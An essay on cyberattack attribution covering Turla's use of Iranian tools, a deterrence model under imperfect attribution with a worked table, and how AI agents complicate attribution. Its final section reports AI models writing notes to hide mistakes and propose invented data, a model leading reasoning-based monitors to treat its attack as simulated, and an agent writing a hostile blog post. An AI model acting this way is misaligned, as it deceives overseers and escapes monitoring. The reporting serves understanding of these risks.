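Britain's cyber agency said that Turla's attacks, "against more than 35 countries," would have looked Iranian to the victims (NCSC's *UK and US intelligence exposes Turla group attack*). The NSA's more technical account says that Turla searched for Iranian backdoors at internet addresses in at least 35 countries, which suggests that the number counts the countries Turla searched, not necessarily those where it got in.

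Taking over another group's operation gave Turla stolen passwords and access to networks that it would otherwise have had to break into. Those benefits, rather than framing Iran, may have been its main motive. An investigator who treats every misleading trace as a deliberate trick could overlook this simpler explanation.

### Why attackers hide behind the usual suspect

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) presents a mathematical model in which a defender has imperfect evidence about who attacked and wants to punish only the guilty. When one country attacks more often, it becomes a more likely suspect in every case. The other countries then face less suspicion and less retaliation, so they attack more often too.

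In a simplified example, countries A and B each have 100 chances to attack. The evidence points to the right country after 60% of attacks, to the wrong one after 20%, and to neither after the other 20%. There are no false alarms. The defender retaliates only when it is at least 70% sure who attacked.

| When the evidence points to B | A and B each attack 20 times | A attacks 40 times, B still 20 |
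| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks that B really made | 12 | 12 |
| Attacks that A made | 4 | 8 |
| Probability that B is guilty | 12 of 16, or 75% | 12 of 20, or 60% |
| Does the defender retaliate against B? | Yes | No |

B did nothing differently, but it can now attack without punishment. It could raise its attacks from 20 to about 31 before the defender became 70% sure again. A's extra aggression would then have led to 31 more attacks in total, 20 by A and 11 by B.

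Concentrating on the worst offender can backfire, because if the US assumed that every attack came from China, any other country could attack the US safely. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* describes the Titan Rain intrusions of the early 2000s, when experts suspected the Chinese government but couldn't rule out Chinese civilians or another country posing as China. China's reputation encourages other attackers to pose as China, and that possibility makes it easier for China to deny its own attacks.

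The model also predicts that, other things being equal, attackers are more likely to imitate those who attack often, are easy to detect and identify, and are easy to copy. The Russian cases fit this prediction, because the attackers imitated North Korea and Iran, which were already known for hacking. But the researchers had both in mind when they built the model, so the cases can't be a strong test of it.

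Better evidence can weaken deterrence. Baliga and colleagues give an example in which a defender learns to recognize a piece of code that only one attacker uses, but finds it only some of the time. When the defender doesn't find the code, it becomes more suspicious of a false alarm and retaliates less often. The attacker then attacks in 33% of its opportunities, up from 25%. Reducing false alarms, however, always strengthens deterrence in the model.

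*The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* advises governments to respond firmly when they have good evidence and to accept that they can't answer every attack. Defenders may have reasons to exaggerate how good their evidence is. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, found that a defender can sometimes gain by sending unclear signals about its ability to retaliate. When Britain exposed Turla, an official said of hackers who hide their identity that "our capabilities will ultimately identify them." He would have had a reason to say this whether or not it was true.

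The model's defender always loses by punishing an innocent country, so the model leaves out a possibility that is important for control over AI. Agencies and politicians within a real government might gain money or authority from a wrong accusation, as long as nobody corrects it quickly.

### What AI changes

Analysts have long used writing and coding habits as clues to an attacker's identity. Mandiant's case against the Chinese army, for example, included keyboards set to simplified Chinese. Language models can write fluently in most languages and imitate other people's style, so a spelling mistake or a foreign comment in the code is now weaker evidence of who wrote it. Investigators have to rely more on records that the attacker can't easily edit, such as a cloud provider's logs, payment records, and the logs of several unrelated victims.

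An AI company's account records are useful but can mislead. They show which account gave an order, but the person using that account may have been a thief or, as in some attacks of autumn 2026, an illegal reseller's customer. If officials had accused the registered account holders, they might have blamed people who knew nothing about the attack.

Another problem is that A and B would leave the same traces if they used a shared tool such as ARTEX. In the example, if each country attacked 20 times, the defender would be only 50% sure that B was responsible. If B attacked three times as often as A, the defender would be 75% sure without any new evidence about the attack itself, so officials would in effect be blaming B for its reputation.

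The scale of an attack has also become a weaker clue to who is behind it. A large, coordinated operation used to suggest that a government was paying many skilled people. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and that no human had directed the attack. From outside, it could easily have looked like the work of a well-staffed spy agency.

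People made this kind of mistake before AI agents existed. In 1998, while the US was preparing for possible military action in Iraq, hackers broke into US military computers through Abu Dhabi. The Defense Department first suspected Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, Baliga and colleagues write, but the hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI about an apparent Russian attack on its voter database, but it was a security test that the party's Michigan branch had ordered. AI developers now run many hacking tests, and officials could avoid some false alarms by asking developers early whether any test had gone wrong.

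AI agents can also leave misleading evidence without anyone telling them to. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe copies of GPT-5.6 Sol that, during training, wrote notes telling themselves to hide mistakes at later stages of their work. In one note, a copy proposed inventing historical data. OpenAI was monitoring only 20% of the samples and took six weeks to notice. OpenAI suspects the model had earned higher rewards for deceptive answers, which would make the notes a side effect of training rather than a plan to frame anybody.

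A model's written reasoning may mislead a monitor that reads it. In September Anthropic tested new monitors on its own incidents, and the ones that relied on written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model led them to treat everything as simulated. The company's live monitors, which can block a model's actions, reliably caught such behavior.

Officials could also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a state's operation as a malfunction. A government caught attacking a power grid could say that its agent had exceeded its instructions. Investigators would need those instructions to disprove this, and the government would have them. Even a confession may not settle whether an agent acted by itself. After an agent wrote a hostile blog post about a software volunteer, the person running it came forward, but Lemieux and Abouzeid still have low confidence that the agent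 acted by itself.

Holding states responsible for any agent they deploy would make this excuse much less useful. Investigators would still have to prove which state deployed the agent, but not what the agent had been told to do.
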